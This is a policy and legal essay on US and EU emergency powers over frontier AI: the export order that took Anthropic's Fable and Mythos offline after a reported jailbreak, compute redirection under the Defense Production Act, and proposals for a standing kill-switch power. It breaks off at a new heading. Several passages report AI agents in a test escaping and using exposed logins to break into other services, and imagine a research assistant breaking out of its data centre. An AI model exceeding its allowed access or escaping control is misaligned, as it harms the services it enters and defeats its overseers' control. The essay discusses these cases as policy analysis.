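The Commerce Department can normally add a product to its export control list by publishing a rule. It can act faster by sending an is-informed letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for the transactions described. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. Those letters usually concerned particular buyers with possible links to weapons programmes, so requiring a licence for nearly every foreigner was new.

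Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions Lutnick cited. One is a regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, on exports that could help military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Lutnick also applied it to Canadians and Britons, and did not identify any intelligence use. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The four House members asked whether the department had conducted the interagency review and given the public notice that they said this section requires.

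Both provisions apply only if something is exported. Transferring model weights is the clearest example, since anyone who receives them has the technology itself. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If an engineer from India on a work visa opened the weights file in San Francisco, the government could plausibly treat that as an export to India.

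A customer who types a question into Fable receives an answer, not the weights, and the Harvard Law Review essay argues that this is not a "release". When the department revised its rules in 2016, it explained that a release has to reveal the technology, so potential access is not enough. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

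The government's best reply is that a model's answers can reveal much of what it can do. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has repeatedly accused Chinese developers of doing this. The argument could justify restricting users who send suspicious volumes of questions, or customers in particular countries. It is a much weaker reason to cut off a Canadian programmer who uses Fable to fix software.

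Rozenshtein offers the government another argument, based on the model's answers. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. Detailed instructions for building such equipment might qualify, and a user who reads them has clearly received them. This argument would support a ban on dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on the whole model, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, which was the fact in dispute.

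Congress has also complicated the government's case. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The bill suggests that legislators thought existing law did not cover remote use, though they sometimes pass bills only to remove doubt. The administration had also given up a stronger basis for controlling models in May 2025, when it rescinded a Biden-era rule that put some model weights on the control list.

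Rozenshtein wrote three days after the letter that its legal basis was plausible on its face. The lawyer Charlie Bullock told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground". The objections seem stronger, because the department's past explanations of "release" count against the order. The Supreme Court's tariff ruling also suggests that judges may refuse to read general wording as granting a power this large.

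### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic complied with the order and did not sue, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, uses Anthropic's models in its drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. It filed its complaint in Washington on 23 June, asking the court to cancel the order. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

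Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers under export law, and that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. The government lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from the firm that represented Legion, mentions no ruling, so the government can make the same legal claim again.

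The Export Control Reform Act would also make a future challenge harder, because it exempts most of the department's decisions from the general law on judicial review of federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials acted outside the statute or violated the Constitution, but it would struggle to win by showing only that they weighed the evidence badly.

### Who lost access

On 14 June, security professionals led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the order. About 100 people had signed it by the next day. They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. They also argued, SC Media reports, that such models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and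 that the jailbreak only let users review code for security problems.

These arguments are in tension, because if other models were nearly as good, defenders could switch to them and would have lost less than the letter implies. The claim that defenders lost out is more convincing for Mythos, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic's partners lost access to Mythos for two weeks, even though Anthropic had chosen them for defensive work and consulted US security agencies about many of them.

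Defenders may also be worse off in the longer term. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) describes experts' fear that developers will remove useful security abilities to avoid punishment. Moussouris said any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, and the new classifier's extra refusals partly support her claim.

The order also cut off allied governments. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models, so an order meant to reduce risk interrupted safety tests. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss of access weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world.

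In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the order damaged AI users' trust worldwide and that this trust will be hard to rebuild. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2. A Japanese developer, Sakana, advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these releases as responses to the order, but training such models takes too long for the order to have affected more than their timing and marketing. Their broader point is still persuasive. A foreign bank that saw Fable disappear in one evening has a good reason to keep a model it can run on its own machines, because no American withdrawal order could reach that copy.

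### The best case for the order

Officials had to decide quickly and with incomplete information. Anthropic had itself said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release without safeguards, and now Amazon, a respected company, had reported a way around them. Amazon's warning was more credible because it stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. Users would lose some days of access if officials shut the model down by mistake, but waiting by mistake could, at worst, have let attackers into banks or power companies. Withdrawing the model later could not have undone that harm.

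A developer is also a poor judge of its own product when it would lose customers by withdrawing it. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, ridicules the evidence for the jailbreak but thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable down when asked. He accepts that the White House needs the power to demand this and should get some deference in an emergency. In *The Once And Future Fable #2*, he warns that a company will probably one day insist its model is safe and be badly wrong.

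Amodei had accepted much of this argument before the letter arrived. In an essay that month, he wrote that government should be able to block a frontier model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks, and that there should be safeguards against political favouritism.

This case justifies a pause of a few days while government testers check the jailbreak. It is a weaker justification for an order with no end date. Anthropic said on the first evening that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, and testers with access to both models could have checked that over the weekend. Once they had, officials would have needed another reason to keep Fable offline until July.

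### OpenAI's delay and the executive order

According to Perez, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, under protest but without an order. It released the model more widely in July. The delay disrupted users much less than the Fable shutdown did, because nobody had yet built a product on GPT-5.6. However, OpenAI's consent was not entirely free, because it had just watched the government take a competitor's best model offline.

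President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409 on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the order provides for a voluntary 30-day government review of new models' cyber capabilities before release, with the detailed framework due by 1 August. The order disclaims mandatory preclearance, so officials cannot cite its frontier-model section as authority for a compulsory licence. The disclaimer does not stop them from using another law, as Lutnick did.

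Officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). That is a weak reason to punish a company, since the review was voluntary and its framework did not yet exist. Another official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. If officials enforce that expectation with export letters, developers will in effect need permission to release their best models, even though the executive order disclaims any such requirement.

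### Europe's power to withdraw a model

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request that the developer of a general-purpose model comply with its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 93 lets the Commission request a measure only if it considers the measure "necessary and appropriate". Before requesting steps to reduce a risk, the Commission must also have evaluated the model and found a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the EU. The article does not attach this second condition to withdrawal, so read literally, it sets a looser test for the harshest measure than for risk reduction. Judges would probably still expect strong evidence, because EU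 law requires official measures to be proportionate.

The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer and can make any commitments offered there legally binding. It must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before it acts, but in urgent cases it can act first and hear the developer afterwards. A withdrawal would cover the EU market, so a developer could comply by blocking users in the EU, which is much easier than checking each user's nationality.

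The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, seven weeks after the Fable shutdown. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet their duties under the Act.

### Scoring the June order

The table scores Lutnick's order on the six parts of an emergency power and sets Article 93 beside it.

| Part | The June order | Score | Article 93 |
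|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No stated reason or threshold | Poor | "Necessary and appropriate", with a stricter test for risk-reduction measures |
| Decision-maker | The commerce secretary, after pressure from several agencies | Fair | The European Commission |
| Permitted measures | A ban on foreigners that cut off everyone | Poor | Restriction, withdrawal or recall, or lesser steps |
| Duration | Until further notice | Poor | No fixed limit |
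| Review | No hearing beforehand and no court ruling | Poor | A hearing, before or after the measure, and the EU courts |
| Compensation or restoration | Staged return after testing, but no published criteria or compensation | Fair | Binding commitments can close a case, but no compensation |

The order does better on who made the decision than on what triggered it, because Lutnick signed the letter and was legally responsible for it, even though Treasury, the White House and the intelligence agencies all influenced the decision. The order was also narrower than it could have been, since Anthropic's other models stayed online.

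Existing AI rules mostly neglect how to restore access to a withdrawn model, but this was the part the government handled best. It let approved users back first and restored general access after testers had examined a fix. However, Anthropic learned the conditions for restoring access only by negotiating. If the government had stated them on the first evening, Anthropic could have started work on the fix immediately, and officials would have had less room to ask for unrelated concessions.

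## Ordering computing capacity to be redirected

An order to redirect compute changes whose work the chips do but leaves every model in place, unlike the June letter to Anthropic, which took two models away from their users. A government might want such an order when an urgent search for a software flaw needs the same machines as chatbots and training runs.

The quickest measure is to give a government job priority on a commercial cloud. The provider can often make room in minutes, because some customers pay less for machines that it may take back at short notice. Amazon gives those customers two minutes' warning. A government could also order part of a data centre to be reserved before deciding exactly what to run there. It may need to direct the order to an AI developer rather than the building's owner, since AI developers lease whole data centres for years and decide what runs in them.

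Stopping a training run frees the most chips at once. The developer loses little if it first saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model from which it can resume. Sellers such as Nvidia decide which customer gets the next batch of chips, but diverting deliveries is much slower because new chips need buildings, power and weeks or months of installation. Diversion might relieve a long shortage, but it would not help against an attack already under way.

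Officials who redirect computing capacity also need a model to run on it. Putting a developer's secret weights on another company's machines gives thieves one more place to steal them from, so officials would do better to use the developer's own data centres or an open-weight model.

### The allocation power

The Defense Production Act fits computing capacity better than it fits AI models. Mehra objected to President Biden's reporting rule partly because it was unconnected to producing or acquiring tangible goods, and chips are tangible goods. The Act's priority orders could cover a government contract for cloud time. The Act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, a power that the Commerce Department holds for most of the economy, according to Bullock and colleagues.

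The department's rules, set out in eCFR's *Allocation Actions*, provide for three types of allocation order. A *set-aside* requires a company to reserve capacity for priority orders it has not yet received. A *directive* requires a company to do something, such as divert a facility from one purpose to another, or to stop doing something. An *allotment* limits how much of something may go to a particular use.

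| Measure | Who controls the capacity | Closest DPA tool |
|---|---|---|
| Government job goes first on a cloud | Cloud provider | Priority order |
| Operator holds back part of a data centre | Operator, or the developer that leases it | Set-aside |
| Developer stops a training run | Developer | Directive |
| Seller diverts chip deliveries | Chip seller and server makers | Priority order if the government is buying, otherwise a directive |

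Commerce may use allocation only when priority orders cannot meet defence needs or would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the economy. It must first write a plan that gives the percentages or quantities it will take, the expected dates and the effect on the civilian market. Each order needs start and end dates, which the June letter lacked. The company must obey as far as it can and may not charge more than it did before.

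The rules also require Commerce to spread orders equitably among suppliers, so that none gives up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. This matters because officials could easily punish a company by ordering it to stop training. Bullock and colleagues describe how officials could, in theory, steer chips towards developers that meet licensing conditions and order the others to work on something else. They call this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the Act and think it unlikely. If only one developer were told to stop training, it could cite the equity rule, but Commerce wrote that rule and could change it.

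A data centre also needs electricity, which is a different department's responsibility. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* reports that an executive order in March 2026 extended Title I authority over energy contracts to the Energy Department. A large compute order might therefore require two departments to act together.

### The limit on controlling the civilian market

The president needs a formal finding of scarcity only if he uses Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. Taking some of one provider's machines for three days would hardly count, but deciding which companies in the country receive new AI chips probably would.

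It is less clear whether the limit covers rented computing. The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* applies the limit to "any material". In 1991 Congress added services to the allocation power but not to the limit, although that same year it named "materials, services, and facilities" in a similar limit on energy. The government could argue that it can ration cloud time without any finding because Congress left services out of the limit on purpose. A cloud customer could reply that the Act's definition of "materials" includes services ancillary to their use, and that renting out a chip is such a service.

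The customer's reading is more sensible, because a shortage of rented chips does the same harm as a shortage of purchased ones. But the finding would not delay a determined president much. In March 2020, five days after declaring a national emergency, President Trump made the finding for all the health resources needed against COVID-19 in one sentence of an executive order.

The DPA Modernization Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would limit control of a material's civilian distribution to one year. The president could extend that by up to 180 days after telling Congress that defence required it. The bill still refers only to a "material", so drafters who want the limit to cover cloud services should add "services".

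### Has anyone used these powers on compute?

The US government is not known to have ever ordered computing capacity to be redirected. It last used the allocation power in April 2020, when a Federal Emergency Management Agency rule allocated certain masks and gloves to domestic use and stopped exporters from shipping them without the agency's approval. Bullock and colleagues overlooked this rule when they wrote in 2024 that nobody had used the power since the end of the Cold War. The government has been more willing to spend money under the Act, but none of the 2026 projects that Roll Call lists is for computing capacity.

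The nearest precedent for redirecting computing capacity was voluntary. In March 2020 the White House, IBM and the Energy Department's laboratories formed a consortium to give COVID-19 researchers free time on supercomputers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined. Scientists submitted proposals, and the consortium matched the approved ones with suitable machines. The arrangement worked, though the members donated a modest amount of capacity for a popular cause.

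### How the United States rationed metal in the Second World War

The Controlled Materials Plan is the best precedent for a long shortage. The United States entered World War II with a system of priority ratings that determined which orders a steel mill filled first. The military could issue ratings without checking how much steel there was, and soon so many orders had a top rating that the ratings no longer helped mills choose among them. Officials created higher grades, but buyers rushed to get those too. In July 1942 the Maritime Commission cancelled a contract for 200 cargo ships at a new yard in New Orleans, citing the shortage of steel.

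The War Production Board, the civilian agency that ran war industry, then tried rationing materials factory by factory, using forms that thousands of managers filled in. From these, the Board could see what each plant wanted, but not which weapons would go unbuilt if it turned down a plant's request.

The Board announced the Controlled Materials Plan in November 1942. The plan covered steel, copper and aluminium, which nearly every weapon needed. Each quarter, seven agencies, among them the War Department, the Navy and an office for civilian supply, estimated how much of each metal their programmes required. The Board compared the total with expected output and cut the requests to fit. Each agency divided its share among its main contractors, who passed portions to their suppliers. Because a manufacturer needed an allotment to order metal, the government could no longer approve far more production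 than the mills could support.

The plan remained a model after the war. Nadia Schadlow of the Hudson Institute quotes President Truman naming the same three metals when he explained the new DPA in 1950. His administration revived the plan the following year.

Ratings for compute could inflate in the same way. A priority order is enough when one agency has one urgent job. But if the Army, the health department and the cyber-defence agency all send rated orders to the same few cloud providers, someone has to decide how much computing capacity each agency gets. Officials could count compute in accelerator-hours (one AI chip running for one hour), much as the Board counted tons of steel.

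But the plan took about eight months to go from announcement to full operation, so it is not a model for a week-long crisis. Unlike steel, computing time also can't be stored. A compute quota should last days rather than a quarter, and unused hours should automatically return to ordinary customers.

### Europe's two crisis laws

Under the European Union's Chips Act of 2023, the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, can activate a crisis stage on a proposal from the European Commission. This requires a serious semiconductor shortage that stops critical sectors, such as energy or health, from getting or repairing essential products. The Commission can then send priority orders to certain chip factories, mainly those that have a special status under the Act or accepted the obligation in return for public money. The factory must fill the order before its other work, at a fair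 price, and is not liable to other customers for the resulting delays.

This power would do little for an urgent computing job. The condition for a crisis is not met when data centres are full but chip supplies are normal. The power also applies to factories, not cloud providers, and TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips in Taiwan. In autumn 2025 China blocked exports by Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, after the Dutch government took control of major decisions at the company. European carmakers ran short of chips, but the Council did not activate the crisis stage.

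The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act has applied since May 2026. It lets the Council declare an emergency in the EU's single market for up to six months at a time. During an emergency, the Commission can ask companies to give priority to goods needed in the crisis. A company may decline, but if it accepts, the request takes precedence over its other contracts. The act excludes semiconductors, which the Chips Act covers. Its priority requests apply to goods, so they probably don't cover renting server time. Neither act is known to have been used to redirect computing capacity. A European government that wanted to commandeer cloud capacity would have to rely on its own national law.

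### An illustrative job

Suppose attackers are exploiting a kind of flaw that could be anywhere in 10 billion lines of code used by power companies, banks and hospitals, and the government wants an AI model to read all of it. Models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. This example assumes that each line has 10 tokens and that the model reads the code 50 times, because it will miss flaws on a single reading.

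- 10 billion lines × 10 tokens × 50 passes = 5 trillion tokens
- 20,000 accelerators × 1,000 tokens a second = 20 million tokens a second
- 5 trillion ÷ 20 million = 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days

The processing speed is the least certain assumption. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in 2025 that a server with eight Nvidia H800 chips processed about 73,700 tokens a second when reading and 14,800 when writing, or roughly 9,200 and 1,850 per chip. At those speeds, 20,000 chips could read the code 50 times in about seven and a half hours. If the model wrote as much as it read, reasoning at length about each suspicious passage, the job would take about 45 hours. DeepSeek's reading figure includes text that its servers had already processed and stored, so unfamiliar code would take longer, as would a larger model. One to three days seems a reasonable estimate.

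Who loses service depends on where the chips come from. If a developer gives up a fifth of a 100,000-chip training cluster, it may have to pause the whole run while engineers reconfigure it, delaying its next model by a few days. If the chips come from a public cloud, a university laboratory, a start-up and a hospital whose note-taking software depends on a model could all lose service. Dodge (2024), in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, cites a federal audit's warning that defence orders for scarce chips may come at the expense of a company making lifesaving medical equipment.

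An order should therefore specify the sequence in which capacity is taken. Idle machines should come first, then those used by customers who accepted interruption in return for a discount, then those running training or other work that can wait. Hospitals and emergency services should be exempt. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from compute controls. The government could do that here with little difficulty, since a few large operators could supply all 20,000 chips.

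The job uses about 1.4 million accelerator-hours. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, the government would owe the provider about $4.2 million. The DPA would also protect the provider from its customers' lawsuits, and the customers would probably bear their own losses. A new statute could do better by covering refunds, the extra cost of replacement capacity and the cost of restarting a training run. It should probably exclude profits lost to a delayed model release, since nobody could calculate them reliably. Even if these payments doubled or tripled the bill, it would be small compared with the damage from a successful attack on a power grid.

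### Buying the capacity in advance

At that price, a government could often get the machines by outbidding other customers. Compulsion is useful when no provider can make room without breaking contracts, or when there is no time to negotiate. Governments can prepare for both situations.

Since the 1950s, American airlines in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet have promised aircraft and crews for military emergencies in return for a share of the government's peacetime business. In August 2021 the Pentagon called up 18 airliners to help move people evacuated from Afghanistan. A cloud provider could likewise promise to supply, for example, 20,000 accelerators within six hours. It and the government would agree in advance on the price, the security rules and which customers would give up capacity. The government could also rehearse the handover, which it could not easily do if it relied on an order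 issued only once an emergency began.

Advance contracts would also help if the DPA lapsed on 11 December. The law firm Haynes Boone notes that during a lapse, agencies can arguably still place rated orders under certain open-ended contracts they awarded before it. An agency that signed a rated cloud contract in November might therefore still be able to place rated orders under it in January.

Publicly owned capacity gives officials the most control. The Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has more than 37,000 accelerators, and the government can interrupt its scientific work without displacing a private customer. Dodge goes further and proposes a public cloud that the president could start under the DPA without waiting for Congress. The DPA's fund held several hundred million dollars in 2024, enough, he estimated, to buy thousands of Nvidia's H100 chips.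 The fund can carry over only $750 million from year to year, though the Congressional Research Service notes that the DPA Modernization Act would raise this to $2 billion. Dodge acknowledges that buying the chips under a priority rating would delay other buyers' orders, so it would be better to buy them before a shortage.

Dodge also raises the idea of a strategic semiconductor reserve, modelled on the national oil reserve. Unlike oil, which keeps for decades, AI chips go out of date within a few years, and stored chips can't be used without servers and a power supply. Keeping 20,000 accelerators installed and idle would cost about $526 million a year at the same $3 an hour, over a hundred times the cost of the illustrative job. Paying providers for the right to interrupt other work should be far cheaper, because they can earn money from the chips until the government needs them.

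These arrangements could fail in a crisis larger than anyone planned for, or if a provider broke its promise because its biggest customer objected. A power to compel is worth keeping for those cases. The statute should require officials to use contracted and public capacity first, unless they certify that it is too small or would take too long to bring online.

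## The case for and against a standing emergency power

A bill before Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) order leading developers to build their systems so that they can be slowed, suspended or shut down. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that lawmakers who want kill switches have left it "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would turn off and when. Careful drafting could answer those questions, but a legislature must first decide whether to have a standing emergency power at all.

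### Developers bear only part of the harm

An attack or accident involving a frontier model would mostly hurt people outside the company that made it. The company would lose customers and face lawsuits, but it cannot pay out more than it owns. It may keep a model running when the public would be better off without it, so someone else needs the authority to stop it. The same reasoning supports supply orders, since a developer earns only a small part of the benefit when its model saves a city's water system.

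Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is the most credible advocate of this view because the authority he proposes would apply to his own company. He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and medicines, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if made badly. He proposes permanent regulation, with a power to block or reverse releases, but an emergency power rests on the same premise. The July intrusion at Hugging Face supports that premise, because OpenAI was running the test and Hugging Face had to fight off the agents. The agents also used exposed logins to get into at least four other services, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

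Competition makes the problem worse. Wasil and colleagues imagine a company whose AI research assistant may soon be able to break out of its data centre. The safety staff ask for a pause, but the executives refuse, perhaps reasonably given their position, because a less careful rival might build the same system first. An order to that company alone would leave the rival free to continue, so a power meant to solve this has to cover every developer with a comparable model.

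Some critics respond by questioning Amodei's motives. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that he wanted strict rules to lock in Anthropic's dominance, and Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* made that accusation. The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay would cover only developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, so it would exempt small rivals but not large ones. Amodei's motives also have little bearing on whether outsiders suffer most of the harm.

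A better reply is that officials also bear only part of the harm they cause. When the Commerce Department took Fable and Mythos offline in June, the harm fell on Anthropic and its customers. The argument therefore justifies an outside check on officials as well as developers. Amodei accepts this, writing that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies".

### A crisis may move faster than Congress

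Congress usually takes years to pass a law on a new technology, and an AI crisis might develop in days. Officials can lawfully use only the powers they already have, so a legislature that waits for the crisis will act too late. In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, an AI research assistant overtakes the best human scientists within a few days to a few months. They say the government should halt its development and secure its weights within 48 hours of detecting the warning signs. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) adds that governments tend to act only after a disaster. Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon.

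But Congress can act quickly when frightened. It approved $700 billion to rescue the financial system 18 days after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Crises also tend to come with more warning than advocates of a standing power assume. An essay on the law blog Balkinization (2023), based on case studies from the early 1980s, found that governments typically bring in emergency powers over weeks, months or even years.

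Eighteen days would still be far too long if Wasil and colleagues are right about the first 48 hours. Laws written in a panic also tend to give officials too much power. *Locked Down*, Leicht's essay on the growth of government control over AI, cites the Patriot Act, which Congress passed about six weeks after the September 2001 attacks.

A more serious problem is that an emergency order would help in only one of the three main scenarios Wasil and colleagues describe. In another, a foreign state steals a powerful model's weights, probably with an insider's help. In the third, a developer publishes a model's weights over the objections of some of its scientists, and within months someone finds a cheap way around the safeguards against biological weapons. Nobody could recall the weights in either case, so Wasil and colleagues recommend prevention. The need for speed therefore justifies a power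 to stop a model that its developer still controls. It might also justify an order to lock down a data centre when intelligence agencies learn of a planned theft.

Delay can also have causes other than a lack of legal authority. A junior official who hears about a dangerous model may not know whom to tell, and a senior one may not understand why it matters. Most of the recommendations from Wasil and colleagues concern hotlines, interviews with developers' staff, plans and drills. Enacting the power without this preparation would probably save very little time.

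### Officials will stretch the laws they have

A president who believes that a model is dangerous will probably act whether or not a suitable law exists. Without one, officials will use a law written for something else, which is unlikely to specify when they may stop a model or when they must let it return. A law written for such emergencies could at least specify both. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's version of the argument, that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for using it. The June order is good evidence for his view, since officials responded to a jailbreak by invoking rules about foreigners.

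Leicht describes an even looser practice, in which officials cite no law at all and developers go along because they fear something worse.

This argument is weakened by the fact that a new statute does not remove the old ones. In 2020, British ministers had a carefully limited emergency law but used a looser one. An AI statute would help only if it were the sole way to order a model's withdrawal in an emergency, or if Congress narrowed export control and procurement law at the same time.

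Americans for Prosperity, a libertarian advocacy group, would rather remove existing powers. Two of its analysts urged Congress in The Hill in 2023 to consider letting the DPA lapse unless lawmakers tightened its definitions and oversight. A lapse would end one source of improvised orders, but it wouldn't affect the export rules used in June, which come from a different law.

### Rules written in advance, and three theories of emergency

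Legislators have some reason to write a fair rule before a crisis, because they do not yet know which company it will affect or which party will hold the White House. During a crisis they know both, and the company has little time to object. If officials obey the rules written in advance, a standing power will restrain them better than improvisation would. Legal scholars have disagreed about whether officials will obey such rules since long before frontier AI.

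Bruce Ackerman, a Yale law professor, proposed the best-known system of advance rules in 2004. Under his plan, the president could declare an emergency after a major terrorist attack and act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of Congress could extend it for two months. Each further two months would need a larger majority, first 60%, then 70%, then 80%, so a minority of legislators could eventually end an emergency that was no longer justified.

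Under a version of this scheme for AI, the commerce secretary could take a model offline immediately, but Congress would have to vote within two weeks to keep it offline. The majority needed to extend the order would then rise, until after about six months 20% of legislators plus one could restore the model. Keeping a dangerous model offline after that would take an ordinary law, which the rising majorities are meant to force Congress to write. The scheme would need adjusting for orders against a single company, because the company could lobby the few members whose votes would bring its product back.

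Oren Gross had taken a very different view in 2003, arguing that extraordinary powers gradually become ordinary once a legal system makes room for them. In his view, the law should continue to forbid them, and an official who thinks disaster is imminent should break the law openly and then ask the public to approve. Approval might come as an act of Congress, a pardon or re-election. An official who did not get it would face the normal penalties, and the fear of those penalties is meant to make officials think hard before they act.

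Gross's approach implies that Congress should enact no emergency power over AI. The approach works best for actions officials can take themselves, such as sending soldiers to guard a bridge. But the developer's engineers must carry out a withdrawal order. If the commerce secretary admits the order is unlawful, the company can refuse, and if it obeys, it may have no defence when customers sue. Officials also seldom make the admission Gross requires. Truman claimed constitutional authority for seizing the steel mills, and Lutnick cited export law.

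Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defended deference to the executive in their 2007 book *Terror in the Balance*. They argue that any government must trade some liberty for security, and that the executive is best placed to judge that tradeoff in an emergency because it has more information and acts faster. They expect judges who intervene to make more mistakes than they correct. They also doubt that emergency powers usually outlast their emergencies. On their view, Congress should grant broad authority over AI and courts should rarely second-guess its use, so the June order would probably stand.

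Their argument depends on the government knowing more than anyone else. It often does in terrorism cases, where intelligence agencies hold the evidence. But the developer holds most of the evidence about a frontier model, and officials learned of the Fable jailbreak from another company. The government may still know more about who is attacking or which foreign customers are suspect. Judges could reasonably defer to it on those points while asking for proof that the model itself is dangerous.

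Of the three approaches, Ackerman's suits AI best, because a statute makes it easier to get a company to obey a withdrawal order and, if it refuses, to get a court to enforce it. Amodei reports that when Anthropic wrote rigid safety rules for its own future models, it tended to spend most of its compliance effort on requirements that mattered little, and it left some of the biggest risks off the list. Legislators can settle procedures and deadlines years ahead with some confidence, but Anthropic's experience suggests they should expect to revise their list of dangers regularly.

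### Powers kept ready get used for ordinary policy

Presidents who cannot get a policy through Congress look for authority they already have. Judges rarely ask whether an emergency is real, and Congress rarely ends one. Presidents are therefore likely to use a power written for an AI catastrophe to pursue policies that Congress would not have passed. Americans for Prosperity has pressed this argument hardest. Its analysts wrote in The Hill that President Biden's reporting rule for AI developers "fabricates a never-ending crisis", and that if AI needs so much oversight, Congress should legislate.

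Leicht expects government control over AI to grow through a series of real scares. Each time, he expects officials to overreach and then, when the public objects, give up only some of their new control. The proponents' own scenarios give this view some support. Wasil and colleagues expect that the United States would likely nationalise advanced AI development after the first 48 hours of a loss-of-control emergency. Nationalisation may be the right response to such a danger, but it is unlikely to be temporary.

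In *Emergency Powers for Good*, Chachko and Linos (2024) question whether every lasting change made under emergency powers is an abuse. Under the usual theory, governments may use emergency measures only to restore life as it was before the crisis, and the measures must be necessary and proportionate. Chachko and Linos point out that governments have already gone further. Between 2021 and 2024 the European Union used the emergency article of its treaty more than a dozen times, including for gas rationing and for a stimulus programme that nearly doubled its budget. Their test for acceptable cases requires broad consensus and protection for vulnerable groups.

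In *Unlawful Actions for Good*, Schmidt and Kimbrell, two analysts at the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, reply that consensus in a crisis is often illusory, because fear raises support for the president and critics keep quiet to avoid seeming disloyal. They also attack the one American measure that passed the test, President Bush's rescue of the car industry. The Senate had just voted down a rescue bill, and Bush, about to leave office, acted with the other party's leaders against many in his own. They say the Constitution already provides a way to measure consensus, which is to pass a law.

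Chachko and Linos answered that time limits and the protection for vulnerable groups guard against agreement driven by fear, and that they designed the test for courts to apply in addition to existing limits on presidents. Schmidt and Kimbrell have the stronger argument about the car industry, because a consensus that leaves out the Senate is weak. The time limits may also have little effect, since Chachko and Linos themselves mention a proposal to make key elements of the EU's stimulus programme permanent.

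The distinction between restoring and transforming is still useful for drafting an AI law. Taking a model offline while its developer fixes a flaw is meant to restore normal service, and Chachko and Linos would judge it by the ordinary standards of necessity and proportionality. The promises Anthropic made in June, such as giving officials earlier access to future models, were meant to last. A statute could forbid officials to demand lasting concessions as a condition of lifting an emergency order.

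Some standing powers also stay within their purpose. American pesticide law lets the Environmental Protection Agency suspend a product immediately, before any hearing, if waiting would risk imminent harm. In August 2024 the agency used this power for the first time in almost 40 years, against the weedkiller DCPA, because of the danger to unborn babies. The power applies to one kind of product and requires a scientific finding, so a president could not use it to impose a tariff or build a border wall. The objection from Americans for Prosperity is much stronger against a law that lets officials do whatever an AI emergency seems to require.

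### Officials may punish companies they dislike

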